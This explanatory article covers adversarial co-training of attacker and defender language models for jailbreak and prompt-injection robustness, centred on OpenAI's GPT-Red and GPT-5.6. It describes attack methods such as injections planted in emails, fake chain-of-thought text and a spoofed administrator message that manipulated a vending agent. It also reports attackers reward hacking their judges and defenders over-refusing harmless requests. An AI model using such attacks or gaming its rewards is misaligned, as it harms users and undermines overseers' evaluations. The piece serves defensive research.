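# Training attacker and defender agents against each other for security: separation, shared weights and the arms race

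## How an attacker and a defender are trained against each other

Adversarial co-training is a machine-learning method in which two programs improve by opposing each other. The attacker learns to break into a system or mislead it, and the defender learns to resist. Each successful attack gives the defender something to practise on, and each successful defence does the same for the attacker, so people don't have to write the training problems. Security researchers apply the method mainly to simulated computer networks and to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants, which outsiders try to manipulate with carefully written text.

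### Agents, policies and rewards

The attacker and defender both learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. OpenAI's teaching page *Key Concepts in RL* defines the usual terms. At each step, an agent receives an observation of its environment, which may be incomplete, and chooses an action. It also receives a reward, a number for how good or bad the current state is, and its goal is to maximize its total reward over time. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. This policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. For a language model, the observation is the text so far and the action is the text it writes next.

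*Reinforcement Learning* (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020) divides methods for learning a policy into two families. Value-based methods estimate how much reward will follow from each choice and derive the policy from those estimates. Policy search adjusts the policy directly, and the language-model work here mostly does this through policy-gradient updates. The agent attempts a task several times, each attempt gets a score, and the update changes the weights to make better attempts more likely and worse ones less likely.

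*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of co-training, starts with a version simple enough to work out by hand. In a group of attempts at the same task whose rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, an attempt with reward $r$ has the "advantage"

$$\hat{A} = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

and the update pushes its probability up or down accordingly. Suppose an attacker tries four times and only the first try succeeds, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all four tries fail, or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. An agent therefore needs an opponent that it sometimes beats and sometimes doesn't. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a defender facing an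 untrained attacker pulled ahead too easily, so they train the attacker alone for a while first.

### A server and an inbox

Shahid, Ishum and colleagues (2025) built a small example of the network setting in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents*. It simulates a single machine with 10 to 15 ports, the numbered openings through which a computer offers its services. Three to seven of them are vulnerable. The attacker can scan a port for weakness or flood it with requests, and a break-in takes at least 300 requests from one address. The attacker can also switch to a new address to avoid notice, but this resets the count. The defender sees traffic figures that combine the attacker's requests with those of ordinary customers. It can wait, slow the traffic from an address or to a port, set a trap on a port, or close the port, which stops the break-in but also shuts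 out everyone else. Both agents learn by deep Q-learning, a value-based method, so not all work in this field uses policy gradients.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that a language model reads. Suppose a user asks an assistant to go through the morning's email and book a meeting, and one message contains an attacker's instruction to send the user's private data to an outside address. The assistant should ignore that instruction and book the meeting. In a jailbreak, the attacker talks to the model directly and tries to get it to produce content that it should refuse to produce. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trained OpenAI's automated attacker of the same name on both kinds of attack. The places where it hid injections included emails, web pages, calendar entries and files.

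### One round of training

Wallace and colleagues lay out their training loop in seven steps. With the email example filled in, it runs like this:

1. The training software samples a task (the user's request, the inbox, any files) and a defender model to carry it out.
2. It chooses the place where the attacker may write, say the body of one email, and a goal for the attack, such as getting the assistant to post a secret key to an outside address.
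3. The attacker writes. It can test drafts on the defender before it submits a final version, and the software throws those test runs away.
4. The software checks that the attack is valid. An invalid one earns zero.
5. The software puts the finished email in place, and the defender carries on from that point.
6. A judge, which may be a program or another language model, scores the outcome. The score depends on whether the attack reached its goal and whether the assistant finished the user's job.
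7. A reinforcement-learning update changes the weights of the attacker and of the defender.

Training goes wrong without the validity check, which is easy to overlook. An attacker rewarded only for success will drift towards the easiest way to succeed, which may well be cheating, such as editing a part of the defender's surroundings that no real intruder could reach. In jailbreak training, the attacker can cheat by changing what the request asks for. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) have the attacker rewrite a given request, harmful or harmless, and add to its reward when the rewrite stays in the request's original category. Even so, when they trained only the attacker, against a fixed defender, its success rate stayed high while its rewrites became markedly less faithful to the original requests.

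Judges can be exploited too. Bullwinkel and colleagues score replies with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and added a rule that cancels the defender's reward when more than 30% of the letters in its reply to an English request are non-Latin, since switching language is an easy way to fool the scorer. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge that picks the better of two replies, which language models do more reliably than giving each reply an absolute score.

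Systems also differ in the last step. Paulus and colleagues update both agents in every round, while Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft freeze one agent as the other learns and swap every ten steps. In the Microsoft system, each agent is a frozen base model plus an adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights (commonly LoRA, or low-rank adaptation). The two agents can therefore behave quite differently while sharing the same base. Switching the adapter off also recovers the original model without a second copy in memory. Training uses the original to penalize the new policy more as its text drifts further from what the original would have written, which helps keep both agents writing readable language.

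### Zero-sum and non-zero-sum rewards

Liu and colleagues make the core of their reward zero-sum, so one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The defender earns points for avoiding harmful replies, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker loses whatever the defender earns. This design is attractive partly because game theory offers a safety guarantee if such a game ever reaches an equilibrium.

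Shahid and colleagues' network game isn't quite zero-sum, though they also describe it that way, including in the paper's title. The attacker gains 100 points for a successful break-in and loses 80 for falling into a trap. The defender loses 40 points for closing a port and 8 for blocking normal requests, but the reward tables show no matching gain for the attacker. These penalties are sensible, because a defender that closes everything is useless to the people it protects.

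For language models, Paulus and colleagues argue against giving the attacker and defender strictly opposed rewards. If the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal of a harmful request nor a useful answer to a harmless one. The defender then trains against the wrong threat. So they swap the defender's targets for the attacker instead of negating the defender's reward. The attacker scores when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so gibberish no longer helps it.

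This objection fits some zero-sum designs better than others. Liu and colleagues label replies only for harm and refusal, so gibberish in answer to a harmless request would count in the defender's favour. This is a different flaw from the one in the objection, and the penalty for drifting from the original model presumably mostly prevents the defender from exploiting it.

### Attack success and benign compliance

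The attack success rate (ASR), which recurs throughout this work, is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attack succeeds. The choice between attempts and cases makes a large difference. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues count an attack as successful on a case if at least one attempt gets through. By that rule, an attack that works in 10% of attempts would succeed on about 65% of cases if it had ten independent tries at each.

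Benign compliance is the share of harmless requests that the defender still carries out. Measuring it reveals whether a defender avoids harm by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues tested a rival method, LLM-LAT, on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. It almost eliminated harmful replies, but compliance with harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 0.924 to 0.004. To discourage excessive refusal, Liu and colleagues make half of their training requests harmless, and Bullwinkel and colleagues also include some harmless requests.

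Some trade-off between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests tends to remain. Bullwinkel and colleagues began with a Qwen model of 7 billion parameters (weights). On WildJailbreak, a collection that includes disguised harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes, its ASR per prompt was 85.9% and its benign compliance 99.2%. Co-training against an attacker of the same size brought these to 31.7% and 95.6%. An attacker twice as large brought them to 21.2% and 88.8%, so the model resisted more attacks but failed to comply with about one harmless request in nine.

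### Why a fixed list of attacks is not enough

Building an attacker is more complicated than training the defender on a collection of known attacks. Wallace and colleagues build one partly because such collections are limited in size and models quickly overfit to them, learning the patterns in the collection but staying vulnerable to other attacks.

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. They trained the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model against a static set of attacks and, separately, against an attacker that kept learning. The static version reached near-perfect harmlessness early in training, but on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts its attack success rate was 0.514, compared with 0.272 for the co-trained version and 0.742 for the original model. Training on the static set therefore gave some protection against new attacks, though much less than co-training did,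 and the paper's claim that this defender "fails to generalize" is a bit strong.

The gap also depends on the test and the training method. When Liu and colleagues added ordinary fine-tuning to preserve conversational quality, the two figures on WildJailbreak changed to 0.505 and 0.372. On a collection of the well-known "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, they were nearly equal, at 0.104 and 0.106. In runs without the extra fine-tuning, training took 44 to 48% longer when the attacker also learned.

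### History

The approach has roots in image recognition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained classifiers on pictures that an algorithm had altered slightly in order to cause mistakes. They wrote the task as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

where the inner part finds the permitted change $\delta$ to picture $x$ that most increases the classifier's error $L$ on the correct label $y$, and the outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that error. The attacker was a search procedure and learned nothing itself, but it searched afresh against the current network. Its strength mattered a great deal. With large permitted changes, networks that had trained on a one-step attack overfitted to it and showed no resistance to a multi-step one. In the same year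 Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, made the attacker a learner too. A simulated robot learned to walk while an adversary, which could apply forces only to its feet, learned how to push them so as to upset it, in a zero-sum game with alternating updates, and they warned that the robot could overfit to an adversary that stayed fixed. Later researchers found that this training can be unstable even in simple settings, according to *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026). It remains in use all the same, for instance for aircraft control in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025).

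In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write questions that would draw offensive replies from a DeepMind chatbot. Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its faults. Before any training, the attacker's questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised this to over 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible". The attacker had found one trick, and because the chatbot stayed fixed, training put little pressure on the attacker to find others. Perez and colleagues suggested training the two models jointly as a next step.

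### Points in dispute

Researchers have since taken that step, but they disagree about how separate the two agents should be. Liu and colleagues use a single model for both roles, which is self-play in the strict sense, and cite the reduced computation as an advantage. Wallace and colleagues also use "self-play" for separate models that train against each other. Paulus and colleagues consider a shared model a mistake, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks on request is already unsafe as a defender. Separation also covers what each agent may know about the other, when each one learns, and who may use the attacker after training.

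It is even less clear whether the arms race makes the defender steadily harder to beat. The pair might instead cycle through the same few tricks while both reward curves look healthy. Either way, the defender's value depends on how well it withstands attackers that played no part in its training, especially those designed specifically to break it, and success against its training partner is weak evidence of that.

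## Four ways of keeping the two agents apart

When researchers call an attacker and a defender "separate" or "isolated", they can mean four different things. The two agents may share no trainable weights. Each may lack information that the other has. One may stay frozen while the other learns. Or the developer may release the defender and keep the attacker in-house. A system can have one of these separations without another, so each needs its own test.

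### Weights

Two agents have separate weights if no trainable number serves both roles. The place to look is the loss, the quantity that training pushes down. Liu and colleagues add an attacker's term and a defender's term that depend on the same weights $\theta$. Paulus and colleagues give the attacker weights $\phi$, the defender weights $\theta$, and each its own loss:

$$\text{shared: } \mathcal{L}_A(\theta)+\mathcal{L}_D(\theta) \qquad\qquad \text{separate: } \mathcal{L}_A(\phi) \;\text{ and }\; \mathcal{L}_D(\theta)$$

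In the separate design, the defender's loss still depends on text the attacker wrote, but training treats that text as fixed data, so the defender's update does not change $\phi$.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, also use one model for both roles. It receives a harmful goal, writes a jailbreak for it, and then answers its own jailbreak. A judge scores the answer from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance), and the rewards are

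$$r_{\text{att}} = \frac{\text{Score}-1}{4}, \qquad r_{\text{def}} = \frac{5-\text{Score}}{4}.$$

A score of 4 gives the attacker 0.75 and the defender 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so a model that receives both, equally weighted, gets the same total whatever it writes. The model can learn only if the update applies the attacker's reward to the words of the jailbreak and the defender's reward to the words of the answer, which is presumably what happens.

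The resulting defender did well against attack methods from other researchers. On Qwen2.5-7B, six such methods succeeded 38.6% to 94.5% of the time before training and 1.3% to 3.0% afterwards. However, all 5,000 training goals were harmful and neither reward has a term for answering harmless requests, so these figures mean little without a measure of how often the defender still answers such requests.

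### Information

Separation of information concerns what each agent can see of the other's reasoning, its state (the conversation, files or network it is working with) and its identity. The test is to list everything in each agent's input at the moment it acts. Papers usually put this after a vertical bar. In slightly shortened notation, the two agents of Bullwinkel and colleagues choose their words by

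$$p_k \sim \pi_A(\,\cdot \mid s, o, h), \qquad r_k \sim \pi_D(\,\cdot \mid h, p_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the attacker's $k$-th message, $r_k$ is the defender's reply to it, and $h$ holds every earlier message and reply. The attacker also sees its instructions $s$ and its objective $o$. The defender sees neither, so it has to infer the attacker's aim.

The limits on what each agent sees are often lopsided. In *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), the attacker writes its reasoning in a marked block that the defender never receives. Wen, He and colleagues tried the same format on the defender but dropped it because it damaged the model's general abilities. Liu and colleagues hide each role's reasoning from the other. Wallace and colleagues let their attacker, GPT-Red, see much more. They usually show it the user's latest message and the original content of the place it will attack. After a test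 attack, it sometimes sees the defender's whole run, often with the probabilities the defender gave to its own words.

Information can reach an agent through its training signal as well as its input. In *Fixed Points in Cyber Space*, Schroeder de Witt, Torr and colleagues (2021) set an attacker who controls a botnet (a group of infected machines) against a defender that classifies network traffic as harmless or malicious. Neither can inspect the other's model, and each acts on its own local observations. But the learning algorithm also trains "critics", networks that estimate how good an action is. The critics receive the full state of the system and both sides' actions. The finished agents run without the critics, but they have learned from a signal based on information they couldn't observe themselves. The test of separation therefore has to cover the training signal too.

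Information can also pass between the agents through shared weights. Liu and colleagues can keep the attacker's reasoning out of the defender's input, but the same weights are trained for both roles, so filtering the input doesn't remove what the model learned as the attacker.

### Updates

Updates are separate when only one agent's weights change at each step of the training loop. In *MAGIC*, the defender learns for a set number of steps while the attacker stays frozen. The attacker writes one attack, the defender writes a group of replies, and the update favours the better replies. Then they swap, so the attacker learns while the defender stays frozen. The attacker writes a group of attacks, the defender answers each one, and the update favours the attacks that did best.

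Wen and colleagues choose this order because the defender reads an attack before answering it. Ideally, the defender would reach its best response to every attack, and the attacker would then learn against those responses. A limited number of training steps only approximates this. Paulus and colleagues object that alternation is inefficient and can be unstable, and they update both agents in every round.

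Even so, their agents don't practise against each other's latest versions. The training text comes from slow-moving averages of the two models. For the defender, the average after each step is

$$\bar\pi_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\bar\pi_t + \gamma\,\pi_\theta,$$

and a smaller $\gamma$ makes it lag further behind the current model $\pi_\theta$. By the test above the updates are simultaneous, since both sets of weights change in each round, although each agent faces a somewhat outdated opponent.

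### Access

Separation of access means that outsiders can't download the trained attacker or send it requests, because nobody has published its weights or runs it as a public service. Published code gives weaker access, since outsiders still need the hardware to train a similar attacker themselves. Liu et al., Paulus et al. and Wen et al. all publish code, and Paulus et al. present their finished attacker as a tool for probing other models. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red (2026), the company keeps that attacker internal and separate from the models it deploys, so that malicious users can't access its skills.

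### Seven systems compared

The systems below combine these choices in quite different ways. "Not stated" refers to the description of the training algorithm.

| System | Weights | Information | Updates | Access to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam (Liu and colleagues) | Shared | Each role's reasoning hidden from the other | Both roles together | Code public; same model as the defender |
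| Safety Self-Play (Wang and colleagues) | Shared | Attacker sees the goal; defender sees only the jailbreak | Both roles together | Release not stated; same model as the defender |
| AdvGame (Paulus and colleagues) | Separate | Attacker sees the original request and whether it is harmful; defender sees only the rewrite | Both agents in every round | Code public |
| MAGIC (Wen and colleagues) | Separate | Attacker's reasoning hidden from the defender | Alternating | Code public |
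| AdvGRPO (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Separate adapters | Attacker sees every reply | Alternating | Not stated |
| GPT-Red (Wallace and colleagues) | Separate | Attacker can test drafts and sometimes sees the defender's whole run | Both agents in every round | Internal only |
| CyberMARL (Schroeder de Witt and colleagues) | Separate policies; critics share weights | Local observations when acting; critics see everything | Not stated | Not stated |

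Self-RedTeam shares all its weights but hides each side's reasoning from the other, whereas GPT-Red has separate weights and a detailed view of its opponent. AdvGame and MAGIC handle weights the same way but updates differently. The separations therefore mostly vary independently, but shared weights rule out two of the others. A developer can't freeze the attacker while training the defender, because any update to the defender changes the attacker too. The developer also can't publish the defender's weights and withhold the attacker's, because anyone who downloads the model can give it the attacker's instructions.

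### Hard cases

Two adapters on one frozen model count as separate weights. If $W_0$ is the frozen base, the agents run on

$$W_{\text{att}} = W_0 + \Delta_{\text{att}}, \qquad W_{\text{def}} = W_0 + \Delta_{\text{def}},$$

and training changes only the two $\Delta$ terms, each for one role. A developer could publish the base with the defender's adapter and keep the attacker's. One adapter serving both roles would count as shared, even though nearly all of the model never changes. The size of the common part is therefore irrelevant to the test, but it may matter in practice, since both agents inherit whatever the base knows and whatever it overlooks. AdvGRPO's larger attacker avoids this particular overlap, because a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a 7-billion-parameter defender can't run on the same base.

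Two copies of one checkpoint (a saved version of a model) also become separate at the first update. Separate weights allow the agents to diverge but don't guarantee that they will. In Paulus and colleagues' Qwen experiments, the attacker and defender both start from Qwen2.5-7B, and they may stay fairly similar because training penalizes each for drifting from its reference model.

The safety-trained Llama 3.1 8B refuses to write attacks, so Paulus and colleagues start their Llama attacker from a version with its refusals removed. Wen and colleagues instead begin by fine-tuning their attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, with the reasoning written out.

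Both agents can share a judge without breaking any of the four separations, because the judge's weights aren't being trained and it needn't pass either agent any text from the other. But the judge's mistakes affect both agents. If it mistakes a harmful reply for a safe one, the defender is rewarded for the reply and the attacker learns to drop an attack that worked. Both agents then move away from the evidence of the mistake, and the reward curves look normal.

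The language-model systems share this risk. Bullwinkel and colleagues use GPT-4.1 to score both agents, and Paulus and colleagues use one model with different instructions for all their judging. Wen and colleagues use the safety classifier Qwen3Guard to set rewards in training and, by default, to score the safety tests afterwards, so an error in the classifier could carry over into the results. They also compared its verdicts with GPT-4o's, which is a useful check.

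In the remaining case, the two agents are connected only by a store of past attacks, which the attacker adds to and the defender trains on. Whether this is co-training depends on the attacker's reward. If the attacker trains against a fixed model, the defender's progress doesn't affect it, and the defender is only training on a growing set of attacks. If new attacks are scored against the latest defender, the two agents are in an arms race, though with a delay.

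A store can also supplement live play. Wang and colleagues keep one pool of goals for which their model failed to write a working jailbreak and another of jailbreaks that it failed to resist. They choose which item $i$ to replay by the score

$$(1-\bar r_i) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the latest reward on the item, $n_i$ the number of times it has been replayed, $N$ the size of the pool, and $c$ a constant that sets how much to favour neglected items. Each replay tests the item against the current model, and the item leaves the pool once the reward is high enough. Without that retest, the model would waste effort on attacks that it had already learned to stop.

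### Search without a training game

Some recent systems superficially resemble co-training. Anthropic's Anvil, announced in November 2026, uses Claude models to search for jailbreaks and help improve safeguards. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 describes many independent Claude sessions that probe a model and its safety classifiers in parallel (*Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞*, 2026). Researchers can suggest opening strategies, and each session adjusts its requests to the replies it gets. Anvil found more serious jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 pairings of a biosecurity question with a classifier, and equalled them in the other.

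Anthropic also uses Anvil to compare versions of a safeguard, such as one meant to stop a model from leaking its hidden reasoning. Against an early version of that safeguard for Opus 5.5, half of Anvil's sessions had obtained a substantial leak after 2,631 requests. Against the current version, that took 9,003 requests. Anvil's results helped to improve the defence, but 智东西 describes no step in which winning or losing changes the weights of the Claude model that attacks. Anvil adapts within a session, and otherwise tends to get stronger when Anthropic runs it on a stronger Claude model. Co-training changes both agents' weights as a result of their contests, so by that standard Anvil is automated search.

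Inspired by Anvil, Skye and Eam (2026) tested only the defending side in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*. They gave an OpenAI model, GPT 6.1 Sol, 12 hours to repair a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B whose refusals had been removed. GPT 6.1 Sol wrote training examples, fine-tuned a fresh adapter for each attempt, and measured the result on a fixed set of questions. On questions held back until the end, judgments of harmful assistance fell from 470 of 663 to 1 of 663, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 0 to 25 of 348, exceeding the experimenters' own five-point limit. The experiment included no attacker that learned, so it can't show how the repaired model would fare against one.

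OpenAI trained GPT-Red together with a collection of defenders, which is co-training. But it trained GPT-5.6, the publicly released model, on GPT-Red's attacks after GPT-Red had finished learning, so nothing GPT-5.6 learned could change the attacker it faced.

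## GPT-Red and the training of GPT-5.6

GPT-Red is the largest published case of co-training for security. Its best-known results concern GPT-5.6, which wasn't one of the defenders GPT-Red trained against. Those results are therefore evidence about training on a strong attacker's output, and only indirectly about co-training.

Wallace and colleagues started GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Training it took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. They included some of OpenAI's ordinary training tasks in the training so that the attacker would keep general skills such as following instructions.

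### The attacker's powers

Most of the defenders' tasks involve searching the web, reading messages, calling software functions or editing code. Wallace and colleagues took tasks that OpenAI already used to teach these skills and let the attacker change one part of each. In some tasks, the attacker can change a single tool response, which is the text an agent gets back from a tool, such as one search result. In others, it can change a few unimportant files, such as market reports that the agent has downloaded for a presentation. It cannot change privileged files, including AGENTS.md, where users keep standing instructions for coding agents. Some tasks also limit the attack's length or require it to match the format of the text it replaces. Programs and language models check that attacks follow these rules.

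GPT-Red can run a limited number of test queries against the defender, which can also return scores from judge models. It has a terminal, so it can write code that tests many variants at once. In one task the defender had to keep a PIN secret, and GPT-Red worked out the digits by repeatedly splitting the remaining possibilities into groups and testing which group contained the answer.

Queries help even an attacker that has not been trained for the job. Wallace and colleagues compared a frozen model making independent attempts with the same model revising its attack after each response, using the same number of queries. Revising broke more of the test cases, and the gap grew with the number of queries.

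### Rewards for each kind of attack

The seven-step loop described earlier covers every task, but the rewards differ between tasks. When the attack is in third-party content, such as an email, the rewards are asymmetric because both agents can fail in the same round. For example, if the defender notices a malicious email and abandons the whole task, the attacker fails, but the defender also fails because it hasn't done what the user asked.

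In a direct prompt injection, the user tries to override the developer's rules, such as never revealing a password. A program can usually check whether the defender broke the rule. The rewards are often symmetric, so one side's success counts as the other's failure.

For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer, and the attacker tries to raise that score while the defender tries to lower it. Wallace and colleagues added two filters. One rejects attacks in which the attacker supplies the forbidden material and asks only for a translation or similar change, since the reply would give the attacker no new information. The other rejects attacks that don't look like a plausible conversation.

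### Trained attackers and frozen ones

Wallace and colleagues studied the method in smaller, controlled experiments on direct prompt injections. The attacker started from an internal "helpful-only" model, and the defender was a smaller model from the GPT-5 series. They trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model, a frozen model that could query the defender, and a model that learned alongside the defender. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

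OpenAI measured robustness with attacks that the defenders hadn't trained on, but five of the six test sets came from its own attackers, most of which were trained. The sixth, TensorTrust, came from an online game in which people try to get past each other's password protections. The average over the six therefore probably favours a defender that trained against a trained attacker. The result is still useful, since new attacks from trained attackers are a threat worth resisting.

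The attacker's success rate during training fell when the defender learned to stop a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. Early in training, the attacker used crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. It later used "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, in which the planted text imitates the defender's private reasoning so that the defender treats the attacker's instructions as its own conclusions. Another group of researchers discovered this kind of attack at about the same time.

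Such a sequence could still be a cycle, with the attacker forgetting old tricks as it learns new ones. To check, Wallace and colleagues tested saved versions of the attacker from different points in training, each against saved versions of the defender. On the one task reported, later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones, whichever defender they faced. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it became good at beating the defender it had practised on but did worse against others, and it was more likely to settle on a few kinds of attack. They give no figures for this comparison.

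### One defender or many

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks even though the defender was also learning. Wallace and colleagues then used many defenders, including models that were robust to different kinds of attack. An attacker trained to beat all of them has an incentive to probe each one for its own weaknesses.

Wallace and colleagues tested this idea by training an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then trying attacks that had worked on one defender on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which they take as a sign that GPT-Red had tailored them. That is plausible, but an attack that works on a weak defender may also fail on a generally stronger one without being tailored to anything. Better evidence would be pairs of defenders in which each resists the attacks that beat the other.

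The nine defenders were also frozen, so this run tested the effect of varied opponents, not of co-training. It suggests that some of GPT-Red's range comes from having many opponents, whether or not they are learning.

### GPT-Red against people

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human attackers using scenarios from a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, the attacker could fill one marked place in the material the agent was reading. In one example, the attacker's goal was to make the agent mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. To succeed, the attacker normally also had to keep the agent's final reply from giving the user any hint of the attack.

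OpenAI built its own copy of this test, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human participants. GPT-Red had not trained on any of the scenarios.

This is a large gap, but the comparison didn't equalize effort. Participants had very different levels of experience and could choose which models and scenarios to attack. Dziemian and colleagues note that a small number of skilled people had an outsized influence on the results. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans with a single attack and no access to the defender, although the humans could try repeatedly. A dedicated expert team might therefore do much better than these participants did. GPT-5.5 improved a lot when it had access to the defender, and GPT-Red did better still, so training accounts for only part of GPT-Red's lead over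 people.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people at everything, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it wouldn't consider. Dylan Hunn, one of its creators, told *MIT Technology Review* that its strength is being "very, very good at finding exactly what will work" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Hunn is describing skill at searching within a given scenario, the same skill the competition format tests.

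Two other trials were closer to real use. In the first, GPT-Red and a frozen GPT-5.5 each attacked a coding agent in ten scenarios, trying to make it leak data. Both had the same tools and could carry lessons from one scenario to the next. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks on harder ones.

The second target was an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the live agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. It did this by making a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. The result shows that attacks developed in simulation can work on a live agent, although this is only one system and few real attackers would have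 such a close simulation of their target.

### Training GPT-5.6

OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the reinforcement-learning stage of GPT-5.6, alongside tasks that taught general abilities and other kinds of safety. Only the defender learned in this stage.

Over several releases, though, the process resembles slow alternating co-training. OpenAI had used earlier versions of the attacker to train its models since GPT-5.2, according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3, according to OpenAI's announcement. GPT-Red then trained against those models, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI expects GPT-5.6 and its successors to be harder opponents for the next attacker.

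For part of the evaluation, Wallace and colleagues ran each of GPT-Red's attacks several times against a defender and ranked the attacks by how often they succeeded. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. This split tests whether GPT-5.6 can resist harder attacks than any it trained on, whereas a random split would have tested it on unseen attacks of the same difficulty. Both halves still come from the same attacker, however.

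They also held out one dataset from the attack training in each area, such as web search or function calling, and held out agentic coding entirely. Presumably GPT-5.6 still had ordinary coding training, but without GPT-Red's attacks.

### Results for GPT-5.6

The main results use different attacks and count different things:

| Test | Attacks | What the percentage counts | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
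| Stronger half, held-out datasets and coding | Stored attacks by GPT-Red | Attacks resisted | Above 50%, up to 89% |
| Fake chain of thought | Stored attacks by a specialized trained attacker | Attacks resisted | 95.9% (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |
| Human attacks from the competition | Stored attacks by participants | Attacks resisted | 100%, after correcting one grading error |
| Repeat of the competition exercise | New attacks by GPT-Red | Attempts that succeeded | Below 4% |
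| Direct prompt injections | New attacks by GPT-Red | Attempts that succeeded | 0.05% |

In the worst of the held-out tests, nearly half of the attacks may still have worked, while in the repeated exercise fewer than 4% of attempts did. The main reason for the gap is probably that the held-out sets contain attacks that had already succeeded against some model, and one set contains only the stronger half, while GPT-Red's new attempts include every failed draft on the way to a good attack. Some of the tests also have ambiguous tasks or faulty labels, which can keep any model from a perfect score.

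GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while its success rate of below 4% against GPT-5.6 is an average over attempts. The two figures therefore don't show that training cut GPT-Red's success from 84% to below 4%. These measures can differ widely. In the human competition, only about 3% of all attempts succeeded, yet participants broke all 13 models.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, defines the attack success rate as the number of successful attacks divided by the total number of queries to the defender. GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes. For attacks in third-party content, the rates were 3.77% for Sol (the largest), 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). If every attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, at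 least one of ten attempts would succeed about 32% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and successes probably cluster in a few weak scenarios.

Some of the difference between Sol's 0.05% rate for direct injections and older results could come from a change in grading. In Wallace and colleagues' experiments, some attackers had learned to exploit ambiguous rules, for instance by prompting a harmless reply that the grading program would count as a violation. OpenAI later improved the grading to remove such cases, which makes the measurement better.

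The repeated exercise was harder than replaying a fixed list because GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks. But GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's output. The 100% on human attacks comes from people who had no connection with GPT-Red, though they had aimed their attacks at older models.

### How much of the improvement is due to GPT-Red?

Wallace and colleagues don't compare GPT-5.6 with a version trained without GPT-Red's attacks. For direct injections, they compare it with GPT-5.1, which had robustness training but wasn't trained against a strong automated attacker. The two models also differ in many other ways, including general ability. On OpenAI's older test of known attacks in search and function calling, resistance rose from 42.3% for GPT-5.1 to 69.7% for GPT-5.4 and 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Earlier versions of GPT-Red may have contributed to the increase up to GPT-5.4,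 so these scores can't separate the attacker's effect from other improvements either.

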